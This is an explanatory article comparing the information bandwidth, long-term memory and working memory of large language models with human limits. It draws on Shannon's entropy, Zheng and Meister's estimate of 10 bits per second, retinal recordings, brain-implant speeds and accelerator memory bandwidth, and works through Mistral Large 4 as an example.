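# Bandwidth and memory of AI systems compared with human limits

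## The three quantities and the units for comparing them

The properties on which researchers compare AI systems with humans include bandwidth, long-term memory and working memory. Bandwidth is the amount of information that enters or leaves a person or machine each second. Long-term memory is what a person or machine has learned and can still recall days or years later. Working memory is the much smaller amount of information available for use at a given moment, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. Most of the AI systems compared are large language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and answer questions by making such predictions repeatedly. These models read and write faster than people do and can hold far more text word for word. The size of each advantage depends on the units and on what one counts.

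### Where the comparison comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison familiar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages he expected digital minds to have over biological ones. Five concern hardware, and one of these is storage capacity. The list is available online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

Bostrom put human working memory at no more than four or five chunks, a figure based on recall experiments. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a single unit. For long-term memory, he cited one estimate that the adult brain stores about a billion bits, and said that even a low-end smartphone holds about 100 times as much. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, so such a phone would hold about 12 gigabytes. He was unsure whether anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime, because people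 accumulate information so slowly. Still, he concluded that a machine could store vastly more information and retrieve it vastly faster.

Bostrom wrote that it would be misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, the chips that hold whatever data the computer is currently processing. He did not explain why, but one reason is that a chunk has no fixed size in bits. Someone who sees the letters B, B, C, N, A, S, A and recognises a broadcaster and a space agency has two chunks to remember, while someone who knows neither name has seven. RAM, by contrast, has a fixed capacity in bits. Bostrom nevertheless expected digital minds to have larger working memories, and he speculated that they might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out by slow calculation.

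His list has no separate entry for bandwidth, although he did mention that one could add millions of sensors to a machine. An earlier survey, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), gives bandwidth more attention. Sotala pointed out that people can listen and read only so fast before they lose comprehension, and suggested that digital minds could send each other much more information at once. He also connected working memory to hardware trends. Computers were gaining processors that work in parallel, while the speed of any single sequence of steps was improving less. Extra processors might therefore fail to make a digital mind think faster, but they could give it "something like a greater working memory equivalent", allowing it to follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. A reference entry on AI advantages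 on the discussion forum LessWrong follows Sotala's categories and repeats the claim about bandwidth.

Both writers were discussing minds that did not yet exist, and neither gave a figure for a machine's bandwidth or working memory. It is now possible to try to measure both in language models, provided the unit also applies to people.

### Bits and entropy

That unit is the bit, the information a person gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, as with a fair coin toss. Learning which of eight equally likely possibilities is true yields three bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. For N equally likely possibilities, the information gained is log₂ N bits.

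The letters of a sentence are not equally likely, so a reader who knows the language gains less information from each one, on average, than a reader who doesn't. In the unfinished sentence "The doctor put the thermometer under his to", the next symbol has 27 candidates, counting the space. To someone who knows no English, all 27 are equally likely, and learning the answer yields log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. An English reader is nearly certain that the next letter is n. Suppose she gives n a probability of 90 per cent and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other 26 symbols, so that each has a chance of 1 in 260. She gains only 0.15 bits if the answer is n, because she expected it, and 8 bits if it is any other symbol. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 8, or about 0.94 bits.

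The entropy of a stream is the average number of bits needed to specify its next item, given what the receiver can already predict. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible items. Entropy depends on the receiver, so the same page has a higher entropy for a learner of English than for a native speaker, and almost none for someone who knows it by heart.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter, trying again after each mistake until they were right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try. From the number of guesses people needed when they could see the preceding 100 letters, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. One bit per character is a round figure near the middle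 of that range.

### How a language model handles text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A token of English averages about four characters. The model then puts the tokens through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Whatever a model can recall without consulting a document comes from its parameters, so they are the counterpart of a person's long-term memory.

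A model's counterpart to working memory is its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the answer in progress all have to fit inside it. The two are only loosely alike, because a context window holds exact text, possibly several books of it, while a person keeps a handful of chunks in mind.

A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, prefill, it can process many input tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values. Keys help determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values contain the information passed on to them. The model stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second stage, decoding, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and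 the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then adds that token's keys and values to the cache and repeats the step for the next token.

A model normally decodes one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Its bandwidth therefore needs two figures, one for reading and one for writing. A person's does too, since people read, listen, speak and type at different speeds.

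### From tokens to bits

If English carries about 1 bit per character for a reader who knows the context, a four-character token carries about 4 bits. This conversion lets us compare a model's tokens and a person's letters in bits.

| English text | Tokens | Bits in a plain text file | Bits for an informed reader | Range from Shannon's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four characters | 1 | 32 | 4 | 2.4 to 5.2 |
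| A book of 500,000 characters | 125,000 | 4 million | 500,000 | 300,000 to 650,000 |
| Four million characters | 1 million | 32 million | 4 million | 2.4 to 5.2 million |

On this scale, the billion bits that Bostrom cited for human long-term memory equal the information in about 2,000 books of that length.

The table has a column for plain text files because measuring text by file size is a common source of error. A computer usually stores an English character in 8 bits, however predictable the character is, so a file takes up about eight times as many bits as an informed reader gains from it. Token counts give a different figure again, since identifying one token in a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits. Each figure is correct for some purpose, but a comparison that measures the machine in file sizes and the person in entropy overstates the machine's advantage about eightfold.

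The figure of 4 bits per token is rough, since Shannon's bounds allow anything from 2.4 to 5.2. Tokens also tend to be shorter in computer code, long numbers and many languages other than English, and a specialist article is less predictable to a lay reader than to an expert in the field. The conversion is probably accurate to within a factor of two for ordinary English prose, and less accurate for other text. The error often doesn't matter, because a model that reads a hundred times as many words per minute as a person also reads a hundred times as many bits if both read the same text. It does matter when the human figure was originally in bits, as with the billion bits of long-term memory.

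### An example model

Worked examples need a model of known size, but the developers of the strongest closed models do not publish parameter counts. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, suits this purpose. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it released the weights for anyone to download on 29 October.

Mistral describes the model on its documentation page as a mixture of experts that accepts text and images and has a context window of 1 million tokens. The page doesn't list a parameter count. The usual figures come from Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), which cites Mistral's technical documentation for a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also attributes the 49 billion figure to Mistral.

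Mistral Large 4 has far more total parameters than active ones because it is a mixture of experts, a model with many specialised sub-networks that uses only some of them at each step. It has 128 experts, as news.at reports, and at each step uses four of them and one shared expert. Of its 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion, or less than 5 per cent, are active for any given token. An estimate of what the model stores should start from the total, because every expert holds something learned in training, while an estimate of the arithmetic needed per token should start from the active parameters.

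Sources differ slightly on the active count. According to news.at, the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, gives about 52 billion. The difference may come from whether the count includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. Mistral published the active count both ways for a smaller model, Mistral Small 4. The difference is 6 per cent, well below the other uncertainties.

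Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Input that the system has already processed for an earlier request costs $0.07 per million tokens. These prices are consistent with the two stages of processing, but they also reflect commercial decisions, so they don't measure speed.

### Three choices that change the answer

Even with the units settled, the result of a comparison can depend heavily on whether it counts raw or usable capacity, whether it allows external storage, and whether it considers one instance of a model or many.

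Raw capacity is what a channel or store could physically carry or hold. Usable capacity is what a person or a model can take in, retrieve or reason with, as measured by tests. The parameters of Mistral Large 4 occupy 16.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, nearly 17,000 times the billion bits that Bostrom cited for a person. But the human estimate is based on what people retained in memory tests, so this ratio compares a raw figure with a usable one. Bostrom's comparison with a smartphone has the same problem. If tests could recover only 2 bits of knowledge from each parameter, the model would hold 2.1 trillion usable bits, and the ratio would drop to 2,100.

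The usable measure of bandwidth is often the task-relevant rate, which counts only the bits per second that affect a task's outcome. A player who chooses one of eight equally likely moves every second acts at 3 bits per second, however much detail a camera could record in the hand's movement. The widely quoted estimate of 10 bits per second for human behaviour counts information this way.

An external store is memory outside the brain or the model's parameters, such as notes, files or a searchable database. If the person and the model in the last example both had a searchable archive of 10 billion tokens, or 40 billion bits at 4 bits per token, the person would have access to 41 billion bits and the model to 2.14 trillion. The ratio would fall from 2,100 to about 52, and a bigger archive would bring it closer to 1. The machine's remaining advantage would mostly be bandwidth, meaning how quickly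 it can search the archive and read what it finds. Pencil and paper similarly extend working memory for someone doing long multiplication.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Only some of the three quantities grow with the number of instances. If one instance writes 50 tokens per second, or 200 bits per second, a thousand write 200,000 bits per second. Their combined long-term memory is no larger than that of one instance, because every copy has the same parameters, whereas each person in a group of a thousand remembers things that the others never learned. The context windows of a thousand instances of Mistral Large 4 add up to a billion tokens, but an instance cannot relate a passage in its own window to a passage in another's unless one of them sends the text to the other.

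A thousand times the bandwidth does not necessarily get work done a thousand times faster. Sotala cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for the gain from dividing up a task. If a fraction f of the work can be split among n processors, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n). The same formula applies to AI instances. When 90 per cent of a job can be split and the rest has to happen in sequence, a thousand instances finish it about ten times as fast as one. Sotala observed that human organisations face the same limit, because adding people lets them do more in parallel but does not speed up the steps that have to follow one another.

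## Measuring how fast people take in and give out information

The most commonly quoted figure for human bandwidth is 10 bits per second, from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology. They reviewed measurements going back most of a century, on tasks from typing to competitive video games, and concluded that people act on information at about this rate whatever they are doing, although their senses collect about a billion bits per second.

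### Counting only the actions that matter

Their method treats behaviour as a series of choices. An observer lists the actions a person might take in the next second, estimates the probability of each, and computes the entropy from those probabilities. Deciding which actions count as different is difficult. An observer who records a finger's position to the micron will find far more distinct movements than one who records it to the centimetre, so finer measurement can raise the entropy without limit.

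Zheng and Meister get around this by fixing a task and measuring the task-relevant rate. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing a different key counts as a different action, but taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 does not. They calculate the rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions and H(A|C) is the entropy left over when the observer knows the full context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. What is left over is noise, such as typing errors. If the typist makes no errors, H(A|C) is zero and the rate is simply the entropy of the keystrokes.

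An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 per second. At five characters per word, that makes 10 keystrokes per second. With 27 equally likely symbols, that would be nearly 48 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister use Shannon's rough figure of 1 bit per character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister put it differently in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, that is about 10 bits. Expert typists depend on predictable text, since they slow down sharply when typing random letters.

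Few people type 120 words a minute. According to the New York Times (2024), the Finnish study behind that figure covered 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute. By the same calculation, the average volunteer produced about 4 bits per second.

The typist may be limited by finger speed. To check, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without moving much. In blindfold cubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory, so the time spent looking is separate from the time spent turning. In memory contests, people look at digits or playing cards and recall them minutes later.

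| Task | What the person has to get right | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a narrated presentation | 160 words a minute, at 5 bits per word | Minutes to hours | 13 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfold | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

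The cube and memory results come from champions, so ordinary people would score lower. The cuber spent 5.5 of his 12.78 seconds inspecting the cube and the rest turning it. Even these champions took in information only about as fast as a good typist puts it out, which is evidence that slow fingers are not the main limit.

Some results are further from 10 bits per second. In an experiment from the 1950s, people saw drawings of 16 objects for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each object comes from a repertoire of a thousand nouns, naming it conveys about 10 bits, so naming two objects seen in half a second gives 40 bits per second. Some of the calculations are also questionable. For the video game Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume 36 equally likely placements per piece and 3 to 4 pieces per second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second, but they report about 7. They describe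 their numbers as rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two. The figure of 10 bits per second is safest read as an order of magnitude.

### How much reaches the senses

The billion bits per second on the input side come from the cones, the cells in the eye that people use for daylight vision. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, which allows roughly 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times per second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel, converts this to log₂(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye therefore total about 1.6 gigabits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide by 10 to get what they call the sifting number, which means that 100 million bits arrive for every bit a person acts on.

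This ratio compares a raw capacity with a usable one. A cone carries 270 bits per second only if the light falling on it changes unpredictably and as fast as the cone can follow. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive similar light, which often stays the same from one moment to the next. Zheng and Meister acknowledge in an appendix that neurons rarely run at capacity.

The retina, the layer of tissue that contains the cones, also compresses the signal before sending it to the brain. About a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, carry its output as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Zheng and Meister assume that each cell fires up to 50 spikes per second, a rate that requires particularly strong stimulation, and that each spike carries 2 bits. That puts the capacity of the nerve at 100 megabits per second or less.

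Two decades earlier, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, had arrived at about a tenth of that, because they measured what ganglion cells send when the eye sees natural scenes. They placed guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes and showed them films that imitated eye movements, moving objects and the animal's own motion. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times to separate responses to the film from random variation. They identified seven types of cell, whose average rates ranged from 6 to 13 bits per second per cell. Across the roughly 100,000 fibres in a guinea pig's optic nerve, this came to 875,000 bits per second. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, so at the same rate per fibre it would carry nearly 9 megabits per second.

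The figure is lower mainly because the cells fired slowly, averaging 3 to 10 spikes per second depending on type. Multiplying 2 bits by 50 spikes also overstates what a fast-firing cell can send, because each additional spike adds less information. Koch and colleagues calculated that a cell firing 40 times per second would convey only 1.1 bits per spike. Recordings from awake mice fit this pattern. In *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, ganglion cells fired about 34 times per second but conveyed about 7.5 bits per second, about the same as Koch's slower-firing guinea pig cells.

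Koch and colleagues treated every fibre as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so the true total could be lower. *The restless brain*, a review of brain activity, gives 1 megabit per second leaving the retina and 10,000 bits per second reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. Published figures for the optic nerve differ by a factor of 100. The most useful is about 10 megabits per second, because it is based on recordings made with natural scenes, though it could easily be several times too high or too low.

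Vision probably supplies most of the total. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects estimates for the other senses, including a set from the 1980s of 1 million bits per second for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. Xie and Alanwar found no modern estimate for touch as a whole.

### Speech, reading and the choice of entropy model

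The table above lists speech at 13 bits per second, but a widely cited study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) gives an average of 39 across 17 languages. They multiplied syllables spoken per second by the average information per syllable. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to talk more slowly, so the information rate varies little between languages.

The two figures differ because they account for different amounts of context. Coupé and colleagues' calculation leaves out most of the help a listener gets from what came before. "Protein" is a rare word, so it carries many bits in isolation, but it carries far fewer after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy".

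Language models can estimate how much information a word carries given the words before it. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used the language model Open LLaMA to do this for a large collection of recorded English conversations. They calculated each word's information in bits from its probability given the preceding 128 tokens, which is more than half a minute of talk. In about 55,000 uninterrupted twelve-word stretches, speakers averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.2 bits per second. More than one word in ten carried less than half a bit.

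The match with Zheng and Meister's 13 bits per second is partly a coincidence. Their narrator speaks 160 words a minute at 5 bits per word, while speakers in these conversations averaged about 196 words a minute at 4 bits per word. But both calculations allow for the predictability of English, and both give results far below 39 bits per second.

Bergey and DeDeo consider 13 bits per second an upper bound if people predict conversation better than the model does, for example by watching each other's gestures. The figure could be too low for a listener whose attention wanders. A stronger language model would probably predict the words better and give a lower figure.

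Comparisons between people and AI require the same entropy model for both. Crediting a speaker with 39 bits per second while converting a language model's output at 4 bits per token makes the speaker look three times as fast, relative to the model, as she should.

Laboratory estimates also depend on how bits are counted. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) showed people up to five arrows for 0.25 to 2 seconds and asked which way most of them pointed. From the errors people made under time pressure, they estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the ability to select what to attend to and act on, at 3 to 4 bits per second. They defined capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrows a person can scan per second, so 3 to 4 bits corresponds to 8 to 16 arrows. Because each arrow points either left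 or right, counting 1 bit per arrow scanned would give 8 to 16 bits per second for the same performance.

Reading is the human activity closest to a language model's processing of its input. Adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, according to research that Xie and Alanwar cite. That is about 5 tokens per second, or about 20 bits per second at five characters per word and 1 bit per character. Using Shannon's bounds on the information per character instead gives a range of 12 to 26 bits per second.

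Zheng and Meister give a higher range for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second, which they calculate from eye movements. A reader's gaze rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 letters, which gives 28 to 45 letters per second. That is 336 to 540 words a minute, well above the average reading speed, probably because the calculation leaves out the time the eyes spend moving between words and going back over earlier ones. Some people can skim at 700 words a minute, but they understand less of what they read.

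Reasonable figures for ordinary adults are about 20 bits per second for reading, 13 for conversation and 4 for typing, so people read text about five times as fast as they usually type it.

### Movements people make without thinking

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister's figures leave out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and another neuroscientist, Andrew Pruszynski, have since made the argument in print.

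Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimated the information needed to describe a person's posture as it changes. The estimate assumes that the body has 14 main joint groups, each with 10 possible positions, and that an observer records them all 10 times per second. The description then takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or 465 bits per second.

This figure is too high because it assumes that a joint can move from one position to any of the ten within a tenth of a second, while real limbs move smoothly. If each joint could only stay where it was or move one position either way, with equal probability, the figure would fall to 14 × log₂ 3 × 10, or 222 bits per second. Joints also move together in familiar patterns, which would lower the figure further.

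Some of the remaining movement follows from prediction and needs little new information from the senses. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, tried to separate predicted movement from corrections based on new information. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target moving along a line. People take about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, so any match between hand and target within that time must come from prediction, and Lam and Zénon counted only the later corrections. These carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became less predictable. If one hand following one target can require 12 bits per second of correction, a whole body crossing rough ground may well require more, although corrections at different joints overlap and cannot simply be added up.

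Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a task. By Zheng and Meister's own rule, variation counts if it changes the outcome, so a correction that prevents a fall counts. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) defends the lower figure by pointing out that someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second, about which face to turn or which sequence to use. Grip, finger position and muscle coordination serve those decisions, so they do not count separately. On this reading, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people make choices and carry them out. It is a poor measure of how much the nervous system does in the process, which is what interests Sauerbrei.

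For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei accepts the estimate and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight". Those tasks include reading, typing and conversation, so his objection hardly affects a comparison with language models. Comparing a person with a walking robot would require a different estimate for the person.

### What a child takes in through the eyes

On the input side, the argument about unconscious processing concerns learning. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. He assumed 16,000 waking hours, 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves, and 10 bytes per second for each fibre:

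16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated that this was about 50 times the training data of the largest language models at the time. He concluded that machines would not reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone.

Ten bytes per second is 80 bits per second, far more than ganglion cells sent in the recordings described above. At Koch and colleagues' average of 8.75 bits per second for each fibre, the child's total falls to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. That is still several times LeCun's figure for text, but much of it is repetition, since a child sees the same rooms and faces every day.

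Zheng and Meister reply to the general claim that the brain absorbs large amounts of visual detail without our noticing, though they do not discuss LeCun's calculation. They cite experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes altered the wiring of the animals' visual cortex. A kitten normally sees edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range, allowing for tilts of the head. A visual system that adapted perfectly to this change would have learned log₂(180/40) bits, or about 2. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe. Those statistics are much the same in every part of the visual field, so the brain does not have to learn them separately for each part.

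The reply works well for simple statistics of this kind. It is less convincing for other things children learn by looking, such as how liquids pour or what a dog looks like from behind, because these would take far more than 2 bits to describe. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly explained how large amounts of information could enter the brain without passing through perception. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't establish how much information enters.

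LeCun counted the data a learner receives, while Zheng and Meister counted what the learner retains, which can be far less. Someone who watches a million tosses of a slightly bent coin receives nearly a million bits, but can estimate the chance of heads only to about one part in a thousand, and that estimate takes 10 bits to write down. A child could also need a vast amount of visual data to learn a modest number of bits. LeCun's total is therefore a poor guide to how much a four-year-old remembers, and the kitten calculation is not enough to work out how much video a machine would need.

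### Could a brain implant raise the limit?

If fingers and mouths were the bottleneck, a direct connection to the brain might remove it. Elon Musk gave this as the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, in 2018. He said people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow, and that a faster connection would let them live in symbiosis with AI.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. They call the belief that our inner life is much faster than this the Musk illusion. At 10 bits per second, a person could do any of about 1,000 things in the next second but will do only one. Having that many options feels like being able to do them all. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps neural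 engineering could never get around the limit, and that nobody really knows why it exists.

Their prediction extrapolates from measurements of people who were using their bodies. Jiang largely agrees with it, but notes that such measurements cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. He thinks the word "bandwidth" confuses the discussion, because engineers use it for the number of neural signals an implant can record. Only some of those signals carry information about what the person is thinking or doing, and the person means to communicate only some of that information. An implant might detect a word that its user is reading silently or has considered and rejected. The user has to select or confirm a word before it becomes communication, and that takes time however many electrodes the implant has. Jiang expects real gains at first, as better decoding reduces errors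 and software predicts the intended word, and then diminishing returns.

So far, implants have mostly helped people with paralysis recover some of the speed they lost. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. At five characters per word, the speech implant delivered about 5 bits per second before allowing for errors. ScienceBlog's *The Brain That Learned to Type Again* reports a top speed of 110 characters a minute, or 1.8 bits per second, for a newer system that lets people type by attempting to move their fingers. All three are well below the 13 bits per second of ordinary conversation. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found a proportionally wider gap between a commercial brain–computer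 interface and a mouse. Users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the interface and 4.8 to 6.4 with the mouse.

Makers of implants sometimes publish much higher numbers. Paradromics (2026) reports more than 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, on its own benchmark. That is the rate at which the device can transfer information, and it is about 15 times the rate at which a person conveys information in conversation. To use that capacity, a person would have to produce intended words or actions at the same rate, and the behavioural evidence gives little reason to expect that anyone could.

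## Measuring how fast an AI system reads and writes

Adults read about five times as fast as they type, and the gap is much larger for language models. In late 2026, leading models could read tens of thousands of tokens per second, but most wrote fewer than a hundred. Models use the same parameters for both reading and writing, and the difference in speed comes mainly from how often a chip has to fetch those parameters from memory.

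### Why reading is faster than writing

Large models run on accelerators, chips that can do many multiplications at once. An accelerator has arithmetic circuits and a separate memory for the model's parameters. To process one token, it fetches each active parameter from memory, multiplies it by a number that helps represent the token, and adds the result to a running total. Each active parameter therefore requires one fetch and two arithmetic operations.

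In prefill, the chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of input tokens, so speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In decoding, which produces one token at a time, the chip has to fetch every active parameter again for each token. The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison, so speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

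NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet for its Rubin accelerator gives preliminary maximums of 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Rubin can therefore do about 800 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Decoding for a single user needs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), so more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

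The imbalance persists on cheaper hardware, though it is smaller. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that decoding took about ten times as long per token as prefill in tests on a laptop graphics chip that can do about 79 operations per byte and on a small chip for portable devices.

*SPAD* (2025), a study of chip designs for language models, found exceptions at the extremes. Memory bandwidth also slowed prefill when the prompt had only 64 tokens, because too few tokens shared each fetch from memory. It affected prefill for very long prompts too, because they put more pressure on memory. Arithmetic began to limit decoding when the system served many users at once.

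### The upper limit for one stream

A stream here means the text that a model writes in answer to one request. Because the chip has to fetch the active parameters for every token, the speed of a stream has a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes fetched per token

For Mistral Large 4, with its 49 billion active parameters at one byte each, the limit on a Rubin chip is

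22,000 GB/s ÷ 49 GB per token ≈ 449 tokens per second

or about 1,800 bits per second at 4 bits per token. Storing each parameter in two bytes would halve it. The limit was also lower on older chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.74 times that of the previous generation, which works out at about 8 terabytes per second and 164 tokens per second.

Arithmetic sets the corresponding limit for reading. Each token needs two operations for each of the 49 billion active parameters, or 98 billion operations. At 17.5 quadrillion operations per second, the system could read about 179,000 tokens per second, 400 times the limit for writing. The tokens in a long input together use nearly all the experts, so the system has to fetch all 1.05 trillion bytes of the model. Fetching takes longer than the arithmetic unless the system processes more than about 8,500 tokens together,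 so only a long input could come close to the limit.

The writing limit above leaves out the key-value cache. As *SweetSpot* (2026) explains, the chip also has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time the model writes a new one. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) therefore calculates the minimum time per token as

(bytes of parameters + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

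A 10 GB cache for a long document would raise the data the chip must fetch to 59 GB per token and lower the limit for Mistral Large 4 from 449 to 373 tokens per second. The same paper divides the minimum time needed to fetch the data by the time a decoding step actually takes. A result of 1 would mean that the memory delivered data at full speed throughout the step, and a lower result means that other delays slowed the model.

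### Several chips and many users

A single Rubin chip could not run Mistral Large 4, because the model needs 1,050 GB of memory and the chip has 288 GB. Four chips would be enough. If each holds a quarter of every layer, they can read their parts at the same time, with a combined bandwidth of 88 terabytes per second. That raises the limit for one stream to about 1,800 tokens per second.

The real gain is smaller because the chips have to combine their partial results several times per token, and each exchange takes some time however little data it involves. Adding chips shortens the fetching but not these delays, so each additional chip helps less.

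Providers also process requests from many users together, which engineers call batching. The chips fetch each parameter once and use it for every request in the batch, much as they do for the tokens of a prompt. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, different requests use different experts. If 100 tokens are each routed to 4 of 128 experts at random, together they use about 96 per cent of the experts, so the chips have to fetch about a trillion bytes at every step.

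| Mistral Large 4 on four Rubin chips | One user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes fetched per step | 49 billion | About 1 trillion |
| Most tokens per second for each user | 1,800 | 87 |
| Most tokens per second in total | 1,800 | 8,700 |

The total rises almost fivefold while each user's speed falls to about a twentieth. A provider can therefore choose between cheap tokens and fast ones. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, warns testers that the speed of one request depends on how many others the system is handling.

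Some providers charge more for faster output. Vercel, a company that passes requests on to model providers, lists a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 84 tokens per second and twice the standard price per token. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 52.8 tokens per second at its standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. It also has a fast mode that is about 2.5 times as fast. Providers can increase speed by using smaller batches, though they may use other methods.

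One alternative is speculative decoding, which gets around the need to write strictly one token at a time. A smaller, faster model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would check a short prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, provided the large model accepted those before it. The average number of tokens per pass is then

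1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

If the chance is 50 per cent, the average falls to 1.9. The speed-up is smaller than these numbers because drafting takes time. It may be smaller still for a single stream from a mixture of experts, since the drafted tokens can use different experts, all of which the chips have to fetch.

Specialised chips can raise the limit. *SPAD* proposes separate chips for the two stages, with more arithmetic for prefill and more memory bandwidth for decoding. The proposed prefill chip can be slower than NVIDIA's H100, an older general-purpose accelerator, when it has few tokens to process, and it loses its advantage on very long prompts. NVIDIA offers racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside Rubin on very large models. Groq's designs keep parameters in on-chip memory, which is much faster than separate memory but holds far less, so a large model needs many chips.

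### Measured writing speeds

These limits assume ideal conditions, and outsiders cannot calculate them for closed models, so the speed of those models has to be measured. The company Artificial Analysis sends prompts to commercial services and times the replies. The figures below come from the 4 November 2026 edition of its *LLM Leaderboard*, with bits calculated at 4 per token. The effort setting controls how many reasoning tokens a model writes to work through a problem before answering.

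| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Seconds to first token | Seconds to finish a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 89 | 356 | 152.1 | 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 94 | 376 | 627.3 | 632.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 78 | 312 | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 67 | 268 | 348.3 | 355.7 |
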